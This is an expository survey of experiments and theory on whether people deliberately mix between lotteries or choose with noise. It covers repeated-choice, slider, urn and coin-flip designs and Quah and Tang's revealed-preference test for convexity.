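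A single choice cannot show whether someone prefers mixtures or has made an error. If p, q and their mixture m are nearly tied, a person who makes occasional errors will sometimes choose p over q and m over p without preferring m to either. Experimenters therefore began to ask the same question several times, or to let people pick the mixture themselves.

### The deliberately stochastic model

Machina pointed out in 1985 that an agent with convex preferences might vary their choices on purpose. If ½p + ½q is better than both p and q, and the menu offers only p and q, the agent can get the mixture by choosing each half the time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned this idea into the deliberately stochastic model. Combining the lotteries in a menu according to how often the agent is observed to choose each one gives a single lottery over final outcomes. In the model, the agent finds that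 lottery at least as good as every other mixture of the menu's members.

The axiom behind the model, Rational Mixing, concerns chains of menus. With two menus, suppose the final lottery that the agent gets from menu B is also available as a mixture in menu A. Then the final lottery the agent gets from A should be at least as good as any mixture in B. The observer can't see preferences, so the axiom requires only that no mixture in B stochastically dominates what the agent got from A. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that choice frequencies satisfy this axiom, for chains of any length, exactly when some complete and transitive preference that respects dominance generates those frequencies.

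People who choose a mixture of two lotteries, p and q, need not have convex preferences. An agent who satisfies betweenness mixes only to break ties, and so does a pessimistic rank-dependent agent, if they mix at all. If someone deliberately mixes p and q, we can infer that they find some mixture at least as good as both, but not that their preferences are convex everywhere.

Removing an option from the menu can distinguish the model from random utility, in which the agent draws a utility function at each choice and maximises it. Suppose the menu contains a, b and r, where r is a 40% chance of c. The agent in the running example chooses a and b half the time each, for a score of 0.5. If we remove b, this agent always chooses r, because adding any a to r lowers the score. An agent who draws u or v with equal probability also chooses a and b half the time each from the full menu, but after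 we remove b, this agent still chooses a whenever the draw is u.

Under random utility, removing an option from a menu never makes another option less likely to be chosen, a property called Regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that an agent who mixes because they strictly prefer to must violate Regularity in some menu. Testing Regularity requires menus of at least three lotteries, so the experiments below, which offer two at a time, can't test it.

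### Asking three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva ran their main experiment with 80 UCLA undergraduates. In one part, ten pairs of lotteries each came up three times, far apart and without warning. Later, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told participants about the repetition. They paid each person for one randomly chosen round, so choosing differently across rounds could not diversify earnings.

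They reasoned that moods and information might change over an hour, but not between identical questions asked seconds apart. Someone who decides by gathering noisy evidence would also have no reason to gather it again when the question is immediately repeated. Giving different answers to these repetitions should therefore be deliberate.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of people changed their answer at least once. When they came in a row, 71% did. Almost all the changes were in four "hard" pairs, where neither lottery was clearly better. In one pair, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, with each token worth five cents. The four amounts in each lottery were equally likely, so both averaged 43.75 tokens.

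Of the 80 people, 61% changed their answers in both conditions, as deliberate mixing predicts, while 23% did so only when the repetitions were far apart, as noise predicts. Response times also supported the experimenters' reasoning. When a hard question was repeated several times in a row, people took a median of seven seconds to answer it the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it took to move the mouse.

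People could also pay one token for a coin flip between the two lotteries, and 29% did at least once. An expected utility maximiser would never pay for the flip. In a short follow-up with ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 Caltech students varied their answers to one hard question.

Two coders classified the questionnaire responses of people who had given different answers to a question repeated in a row. Of the 52 people they classified alike, 41 said they had varied their answers on purpose. About 70% of those who gave deliberate reasons mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. This is good evidence that the mixing was deliberate, but weaker evidence that it came from a preference over final lotteries. One person wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options," but varying the answers does not increase those chances when only one round counts.

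Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test depends on assumptions about noise. If a person's tastes change with every question, random utility also predicts different answers when the same question is repeated in a row.

### Choosing with a slider

Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, had 144 undergraduates at UC San Diego choose mixtures directly. In each of 79 tasks, the students used a slider to mix two lotteries over $2, $10 and $30. A pie chart showed the final probabilities at each slider position, so the students did not have to calculate them.

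An expected utility maximiser moves the slider to one end unless they are indifferent between the two lotteries, and they can be indifferent only in tasks that share a single slope in the probability triangle. But 131 people chose mixtures in tasks with different slopes, and only one person's choices fitted expected utility exactly.

To check that people were not moving the slider at random, Feldman and Rehbeck counted how many of each person's choices could be explained by a single ranking that respects dominance. For 141 of the 144 people, the count was higher than for 95% of simulated people who placed the slider at random. This rules out pure noise, but not an expected utility maximiser who often stops short of the end of the slider, since such a person would also score much higher than the simulated people.

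Participants then faced two of the pairs again as ordinary choices, three times in a row. The correlation between the slider position and the share of these choices that went to a given lottery was 0.42 for one pair and 0.33 for the other. The two matched exactly for 58 people in one pair and 113 in the other, all of whom took the same lottery every time. Three choices can produce only thirds, and the slider moved in whole percentages, so an exact match was possible only at 0% or 100%. When Feldman and Rehbeck dropped the people who had always chosen the lottery at one end of the slider, the correlations were 0.29 among the remaining 86 people and 0.56 among the remaining 32. They describe these results as suggestive.

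### Mixing in a worse bet

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, asked whether the same people mix in different settings. Each of 84 students at Ohio State University made every choice twenty times on one screen, and the experimenters paid them for one of the twenty. Some problems offered a choice between a sure $15 and a gamble that paid $25 or $5. In others, both bets paid $25 or $5, but one had a higher chance of paying $25. The students also played two kinds of game, one in which they knew how often opponents had taken each action in the past and one against other people in the room. A person counted as mixing in a problem if they didn't choose the same bet at least 18 times out of 20.

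About half of the students (52%) mixed in all four settings and 17% mixed in none, so mixing looks like a stable trait. But 64% mixed in at least one problem where one bet was plainly worse. When the better bet had an 80% chance of $25, those who mixed chose the worse one an average of 4.5 times out of 20. A separate group of 93 people faced each choice once, and more than 90% chose the better bet.

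A convex preference can't account for this, because with only two prizes, nobody who wants the higher chance of $25 gains from mixing. Even someone whose ideal was, say, a 60% chance of $25 would behave differently. When the two bets offered an 80% and a 20% chance of $25, people could mix them to get any chance in between, and when the bets offered 75% and 25%, they could get any chance in that narrower range. Someone who chose 60% from the wider range should also choose it from the narrower one. In 82% of the comparisons that could test this, people did not make the same choice in both.

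Agranov and colleagues also tested several other explanations. Some people might have expected the draws to balance out, but mixing was just as common when a single draw decided all twenty bets. Some might have been trying to please the experimenters, so an online version asked people, as a favour, to choose the same bet every time. That made no difference either.

When people made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed in a worse bet fell to 41%, but mixing between the gamble and the sure $15 did not fall. So people seem to mix in worse bets partly because they fail to think about each choice separately. Convex preferences could still explain the mixing between the gamble and the sure amount, which involves three prizes.

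For people who mix everywhere, Agranov and colleagues suggest a model in which people value randomising for its own sake, in addition to the expected value of the bets they choose. The model fits reasonably well. It implies that people choose the gamble more often when its chance of $25 is higher, and those who mixed in these problems violated this in an average of 2.67 of the 15 comparisons. But as Agranov and colleagues admit, the model explains mixing by assuming a taste for mixing.

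Agranov and Ortoleva found almost no mixing when one lottery dominated the other, but in their pairs the better lottery paid at least as much on every face of the die. In the Ohio experiment, the worse bet won on some of the balls, so people could hope to guess which draws would favour it.

### Noise that grows as lotteries get closer

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, defend the older view that inconsistent choices are errors. People make more errors when two options have similar utilities, a regularity they call strength of preference. They first reexamined the data of Agranov and Ortoleva, who had concluded that differences in expected utility did not explain which questions produced inconsistent answers. Agranov and Ortoleva's regression also included labels for hard and easy pairs. Because expected values differed by at most 7.25 tokens in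 every hard pair and by at least 15 in every easy one, the labels already captured most of the difference in utility, and the regression could not separate their effects.

For a new experiment, they recruited 103 students in Zurich and used 37 pairs, 30 of them designed to fill this gap. Each pair came up four times, never consecutively. They estimated each person's utility function from choices in 20 further pairs. Across the whole range of pairs, people chose less consistently when the estimated utilities of the two options were closer.

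This pattern alone is not evidence against convex preferences, which also favour mixing lotteries of similar value. The agent in the running example would mix a with a 50% chance of b, but not with a 20% chance of b, because the 20% chance is worth so little that mixing it in loses more value than the hedge adds.

In a later part of the experiment, people chose among five urns for each of the same 37 pairs. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two lotteries. The urns offered mixtures of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the same proportions that four repeated choices can produce. People who varied more in repeated choices also tended to pick mixed urns more often, with a correlation of 0.775. But the urn's proportions matched the person's repeated choices in only 15% of the 945 cases where someone picked a mixed urn. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that people were not varying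 their answers to produce the mixture they wanted.

This test is too strict, because someone who wants an even mixture and tosses a mental coin at each repetition will split four choices two and two only 37.5% of the time. Across all 945 cases, the same calculation gives an expected match of about 40%, still far above the observed 15%. Mental coins would also produce the same answer four times in about 25% of cases, but people did so in 61%. So most people who picked a mixture when offered one had not been creating one for themselves.

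Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran two online experiments to measure how often people choose a coin flip between two lotteries. In the first, with 225 participants, they announced a tax that halved every payoff in some rounds, which brought the two lotteries closer in utility. Coin flips rose from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices, a statistically significant but small increase. In the second, with 221 participants, they charged up to 50 pence for the flip, and 165 people never paid for one. This is weak evidence against a taste for mixing because, as Agranov and Ortoleva had noted, people who can randomise in their heads need not pay for a coin flip.

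Strength of preference also has trouble explaining choices where one option dominates the other. In one pair, students chose between 98 for sure and 103 for sure. The utilities are close, so a model that adds random noise to the utility of each lottery predicts many errors, but only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if the noise is in risk aversion instead, because no degree of risk aversion makes 98 better than 103. Cautious expected utility also predicts that nobody will mix in a dominated lottery.

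### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, offers people the mixture they made as an option in the second part of the experiment. For example, someone who combined lotteries p and q into a mixture that is 70% p then chooses between p and that mixture, and may again mix the two. The explanations make different predictions about this second choice.

- If the person made the mixture because it was the best available, they should take all of it. Every option in the second part was also available in the first.
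- If the 70% reflects a noisy preference for p, and the person otherwise satisfies betweenness, then p is better than the mixture. The person should lean towards p again.
- If the person does not know which lottery they prefer, they should skip both questions and accept a default that the experimenter does not disclose.

Adeney recruited 900 people online and kept 676 after removing those who failed comprehension questions or skipped too much. One group used a slider with eleven positions. A second group used the same slider but learned at the start of the second part that their earlier mixtures would return. The third chose between p and q ten times on one screen, and their choices determined the mixture.

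| | Slider | Slider, told that mixtures return | Ten repeated choices | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits convex preferences | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Fits noisy choice | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 60–68% |

The percentages cover cases where someone made a genuine mixture and answered the follow-up question, and some cases fit both explanations. Adeney concludes that mixing comes mainly from noise and that less than 15% of observations fit convex preferences. That figure holds for two of the three groups. In the third, where people were told that their mixtures would reappear, the share was 23.7%, significantly higher than random answers would give. Perhaps some people in the other groups did not recognise a lottery they would have wanted, but the announcement may also have prompted people in the third group to choose their mixtures.

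The criterion for convex preferences is stricter than the one for noisy choice. To fit convex preferences, a person must put at least 90% of the weight on the earlier mixture, which leaves little room for error. To fit noisy choice, they only have to lean the same way as before or split evenly. Anyone who split evenly in the first part fits noisy choice whatever they did later. These cases make up 31% of the observations in the slider group. Of the rest, 65% fit noisy choice, compared with 55% for random answers.

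The most informative choices were between the mixture and the lottery that made up more than half of it, because convexity and noise predict opposite answers. In the slider group, 56% of these answers leaned towards the single lottery, 31% leaned towards the mixture and 13% were even splits. Only 12% put at least 90% of the weight on the mixture. Noise explains these answers better than convexity does, but it still leaves many unexplained.

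The design provides less evidence about people who don't know what they want. People in the slider group skipped 8.7% of the questions in the first part, and after skipping one they still answered its follow-up 76% of the time. But as Adeney notes, people like to answer questions, so someone without a clear preference may move the slider anyway. The experiment cannot distinguish that person from someone who has a preference and applies it noisily.

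The explanation matters for anyone who chooses for other people. Adeney argues that if a person picks p 70% of the time because of noise, a planner should give them p. If they were deliberately producing a 70% mixture, they would be better off with the mixture.

### How often people take a mixture

The experiments also disagree about how common mixing is.

| Experiment | How people could mix | People | Share of choices that mixed |
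|---|---|---|---|
| Adeney | Slider with 11 positions | 233 | 49.5% |
| Feldman and Rehbeck | Slider with 101 positions | 144 | 44.6% |
| Adeney | Ten choices on one screen | 212 | 34.4% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Five urns | 103 | 24.8% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Free coin flip, seven pairs | 221 | 11.9% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Free coin flip, 37 pairs without the tax | 225 | 4.7% |
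| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Coin flip at 10 to 50 pence, seven pairs | 221 | 4.5% |

Some of this variation comes from the lotteries, since people have less reason to mix when one lottery is much better. But the lotteries don't explain the gap between the urns and the untaxed coin flips, which used the same 37 pairs. Part of that gap arises because a coin offers only an even mixture, yet people chose the even urn in 8.8% of cases and the coin in 4.7%. The urn experiment took place in a laboratory with higher payments, and the coin flips took place online.

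The device people use to choose a mixture may also affect their choices. A slider presents every mixture as an ordinary option. Feldman and Rehbeck's slider started in the middle, although they hid the pie chart until people moved the slider. A coin flip looks more like handing over the decision. An agent with convex preferences over final lotteries would want the same mixture from a slider, an urn or a coin.

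## Which choices would show that a preference is not convex?

A preference is not convex if some mixture is worse than both of its components. The pessimistic rank-dependent agent, for example, values $4 for sure and a 2/3 chance of $9 at $4 each, but values their even mixture at $3.33. An observer who sees the agent choose the $4 over the mixture learns only that the $4 is at least as good, since the two could be tied. Someone who is indifferent among all lotteries has a convex preference and could make any choices.

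Evidence against convexity therefore needs some strict preferences, and one way to get them is to add 50 cents to every prize in the mixture. The pessimist now values the mixture at $3.83, so they still choose the $4 over it, and they also choose the gamble over it. Anyone who makes these two choices and prefers more money to less must find the original mixture strictly worse than both the $4 and the gamble, because it is strictly worse than the improved mixture. No convex preference allows this.

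Choices can conflict with convexity even when no mixture is ranked below both of its components. Heufer (2013), in *Quasiconcave preferences on the probability simplex*, gave conditions for detecting such conflicts, with fairness experiments in mind where a "dictator" chooses probabilities of winning. Quah and Tang later found a test that works for any collection of weak and strict comparisons.

### The worst member of a menu

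If an agent's preference is convex, every mixture of lotteries from a finite menu is at least as good as the menu's worst member. So is any lottery that the agent finds at least as good as one of those mixtures, and so is any mixture of the lotteries included so far. Adding lotteries in these two ways for as long as there are new ones to add gives a set that can be called the menu's extended hull. Everything in it must be at least as good as the menu's worst member, whichever member that is.

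A member therefore cannot be the worst if the data show that it is strictly better than something in the extended hull. If the data rule out every member of a menu in this way, no convex preference fits them. Quah and Tang's main theorem is the converse. If every finite menu has a member that the data do not rule out, some convex preference fits all the data.

For example, let p, q and r be three lotteries that form a triangle, and suppose the agent strictly prefers

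- p to ½q + ½r,
- q to ½p + ½r,
- r to ½p + ½q.

An agent who ranks p, q and r above everything else would make these choices, so the choices involve no cycle. But one of p, q and r must be the worst, or tied for worst, and the agent strictly prefers it to a mixture of the other two, which convexity forbids. An observer needs all three choices to show this, because any two of them fit a convex preference.

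Weak comparisons matter because they enlarge the extended hull. If the third choice is instead a strict preference for r over some lottery s outside the triangle, the data fit a convex preference. But if the agent also finds s at least as good as an equal mixture of p, q and r, then s joins the extended hull. The agent strictly prefers r to s, so r cannot be the worst member either, and the data are again inconsistent with convexity.

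### Checking fewer menus

A lottery that the data never show to be strictly better than anything could always be the worst, so only menus without such lotteries need checking. Three lotteries make 7 menus, but 37 make about 137 billion. Quah and Tang found a method that needs at most one check per lottery. It starts with the largest menu, drops every member that could be the worst, and repeats with what remains. The data fit a convex preference if no lotteries remain at the end, and don't fit one if a round drops nothing while some are left.

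Suppose the agent strictly prefers p to ½q + ½r, q to ½p + ½r, and r to s.

1. The extended hull of p, q and r is the triangle. It contains the mixtures that lost to p and q, but not s. Only r could be the worst, so r drops out.
2. The extended hull of p and q is the segment between them. Neither of the losing mixtures lies on it, so both p and q could be the worst, and both drop out.

The menu is empty, so the data are consistent with a convex preference. The rounds also produce one such preference, which ranks the segment between p and q first, the rest of the triangle second and all other lotteries last.

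The shortcut never misses a violation. If every member of some menu is strictly better than something in that menu's extended hull, those members are also strictly better than something in the extended hull of any menu that contains it, because the larger menu's hull contains the smaller one's. No round can drop them, so a starting menu that includes them never becomes empty.

The test also yields predictions. Since only r could be the worst of the three, every convex preference that fits these data ranks p, q and all their mixtures strictly above r, even though the agent never chose between r and any of them. In general, every convex preference that fits the data ranks x at least as high as y exactly when adding a strict preference for y over x would make the data fail the test.

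### Adding stochastic dominance

If the agent respects stochastic dominance, the observer gains infinitely many strict comparisons, but the test still takes finitely many checks because dominance satisfies independence. Suppose a menu contains x and y, and x dominates ½x + ½y. By independence, x dominates y. Replacing x with y in any mixture makes the mixture worse, so if the menu fails the test, it still fails without x. Quah and Tang use this argument to remove every lottery that the agent's choices don't involve.

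If the observer treats each choice as a strict preference, convexity requires every set of chosen lotteries to have a member x such that no lottery the agent rejected in favor of x equals or dominates a mixture of the set's members.

Whether the choices in Quah and Tang's example show that a preference is not convex depends on which kind of dominance the agent respects. With prizes rescaled to run from $0 to $100, the agent prefers each of F₁ and F₂ to G. F₁ pays between $0 and $12.50 with probability ¼ and between $50 and $87.50 with probability ¾. F₂ pays between $12.50 and $50 with probability ¾ and between $87.50 and $100 with probability ¼. Within each range, all amounts are equally likely, so the even mixture of F₁ and F₂ makes every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely.

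| Lottery | $0 to $25 | $25 to $75 | $75 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁, F₂ and every mixture of them | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| G | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Every mixture of F₁ and F₂ has a higher chance than G of paying more than $75, so G does not first-order dominate any of them. The choices are therefore consistent with a convex preference that respects first-order dominance.

Second-order dominance also requires the agent to dislike mean-preserving spreads. The even mixture of F₁ and F₂ is a spread of G, since the mixture and G both average $50 and G has more probability in the middle. The agent must therefore prefer G to the mixture. But the agent prefers both F₁ and F₂ to G, and convexity makes the mixture at least as good as the worse of the two, so the agent must also prefer the mixture to G. So no preference that is both convex and risk averse fits these two choices.

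### Which kinds of continuity come free

Quah and Tang prove that if the data involve finitely many chosen lotteries and pass the test with dominance, a quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous utility function also fits them. An agent with such a function has a best lottery in every closed menu, so the observer can predict choices from menus outside the data.

A convex preference can fit a person's choices without being fully continuous. Quah and Tang show this with bundles of goods, and their argument carries over to lotteries. Suppose someone chooses a 50% chance of $100 over $41 for sure, but chooses $40 for sure over a 50-50 mixture of $40 and that gamble. If choosing an option means only that it is at least as good as the alternative, a convex preference that respects first-order dominance fits both choices, provided the person is indifferent between the mixture and $40.

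A convex preference that fits these choices cannot be continuous. If it were, a slightly smaller chance of $100 would also be better than $40. By convexity, an even mixture of $40 and this weaker gamble would be at least as good as $40. The original mixture, which uses the 50% chance, dominates that one, so it would be strictly better than $40, yet the person chose $40. The preference must therefore rank a 50% chance of $100 above $41, but every smaller chance below $40.

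If we read the choices as strict, these data fail the test. If finitely many strict choices pass, the convex preference that explains them can also be chosen to be continuous, as long as finitely many utility functions describe the dominance order. This holds when the list of prizes is finite.

Quah and Tang prove that if finitely many strict choices among information sources, such as medical tests of different accuracy, fit a convex preference that always values better information, they also fit a preference that ranks each source by its lowest value across several decision problems where the information might be used. The proof uses one separating hyperplane for each rejected option, and it also works for lotteries once the requirement to value better information is dropped. A finite set of strict choices therefore can't distinguish a general convex preference from one that ranks lotteries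 by the lowest of several expected utilities, even though the two theories differ.

### What 103 people's choices show

Quah and Tang applied the test to the urn choices from the Zurich experiment of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, in which 103 students picked one of five mixtures for each of 37 pairs of lotteries. They took each choice to show that the chosen mixture was at least as good as the other four, so all strict comparisons came from dominance. To allow for mistakes, they also counted the students whose choices passed the test once up to four problems were dropped.

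| Problems dropped, at most | First-order dominance | First-order dominance and convexity | Second-order dominance | Second-order dominance and convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 103 | 103 | 72 | 57 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 103 | 103 | 92 | 80 |

With first-order dominance, convexity excluded none of the students. This is weak evidence that they had convex preferences, because choices from menus like these can hardly show that preferences are not convex. Offered the $4, the gamble and mixtures of the two, the pessimist would take either the $4 or the gamble. If they took the $4, the observer would learn that it was at least as good as everything else on the menu, but not how the gamble compared with the mixtures. Any single choice from such a menu fits a convex preference that peaks at the chosen option, unless the choice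 violates dominance, so only conflicts between choices from different pairs can count against convexity.

Some menus can never provide evidence against convexity. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's choices at fixed prices fit some preference for more over less, they also fit a convex one. Quah and Tang extend this result to infinitely many choices and to every menu whose complement is convex. If a mixture of y and z is on such a menu, then y or z must be on it too. So whenever the choice of x shows that x is at least as good as the mixture, it also shows that x is at least as good as one of the components, and assuming convexity creates no new conflict among the choices. Evidence against convexity must come from menus that offer a mixture without either component, like the menu with the improved mixture and the $4.

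The test with second-order dominance has more power, partly because second-order dominance ranks the two lotteries in 11 of the 37 pairs, while first-order dominance ranks them in only one. A risk-averse person has to choose the better lottery outright in all 11, so one lapse is enough to fail. This helps explain why 83 people failed even when convexity was not required.

When one problem may be dropped, 46 people fit without convexity, and requiring convexity excludes 12 of them. This gap is the evidence that caution and risk aversion do not always go together, but mistakes could explain much of it, since a test with more requirements gives people more ways to fail. When two problems may be dropped, 57 people fit with convexity, more than the 46 who fit without it when only one may be dropped.

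Unlike Feldman and Rehbeck in their slider experiment, Quah and Tang don't report how often random choices would pass. Without that rate, we can't tell how strongly the 100 people who pass support convexity, or how much of the gap under second-order dominance is due to noise.

### Axioms that no finite data can refute

Two strict preferences are enough to refute convexity, one for p over q and one for q over a mixture of the two. Betweenness is just as easy to refute, but Segal (2023), in *∀ or ∃?*, replaced it with a much weaker axiom. If a person is indifferent between p and q, the axiom requires only that they are also indifferent between these and at least one mixture that gives both positive weight. No finite data can refute this, because the weight can differ from pair to pair and an observer can test only finitely many weights, so the required mixture could always have a weight not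 yet tested.

Together with continuity and monotonicity, however, the weak axiom implies full betweenness. Suppose p and q tie but some mixture m is better than both. By continuity, there is a first lottery that ties with p on the way from m to p, and another on the way from m to q. These two lotteries tie, so the weak axiom requires some lottery between them to tie with both. But every lottery between them is better than p, a contradiction. The same argument works if m is worse, so any mixture of tied lotteries ties with them, and monotonicity then gives the rest of betweenness.

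No choices can refute continuity by itself either, because it requires only that if p is better than q, lotteries close enough to p are also better than q, without specifying how close. But when the pessimist chooses both the $4 and the gamble over the improved mixture, those choices refute the combination of weak betweenness, continuity and monotonicity, though they don't show which of the three is at fault. Segal suggests trying to understand why attractive rules conflict instead of looking for the faulty one.

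The proof depends on continuity. Segal describes an agent who ranks lotteries by their expected payoff and breaks ties against those whose chance of paying nothing is between 1/3 and 2/3. A 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 both average $9, and they tie because their chances of paying nothing, 10% and 90%, are outside that range. A 50-50 mixture of the two pays nothing half the time, so the agent likes it less than either. A mixture that puts 90% weight on the $10 lottery pays nothing only 18% of the time, so it ties with both, as the weak axiom requires.

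Convexity can be weakened in the same way, by requiring only that if p and q tie, at least one mixture with positive weight on both is at least as good as they are. For continuous preferences, this is equivalent to convexity, by the argument about the nearest ties. Segal's agent satisfies the weak version but does not have convex preferences, because the even mixture is worse than both of its components.
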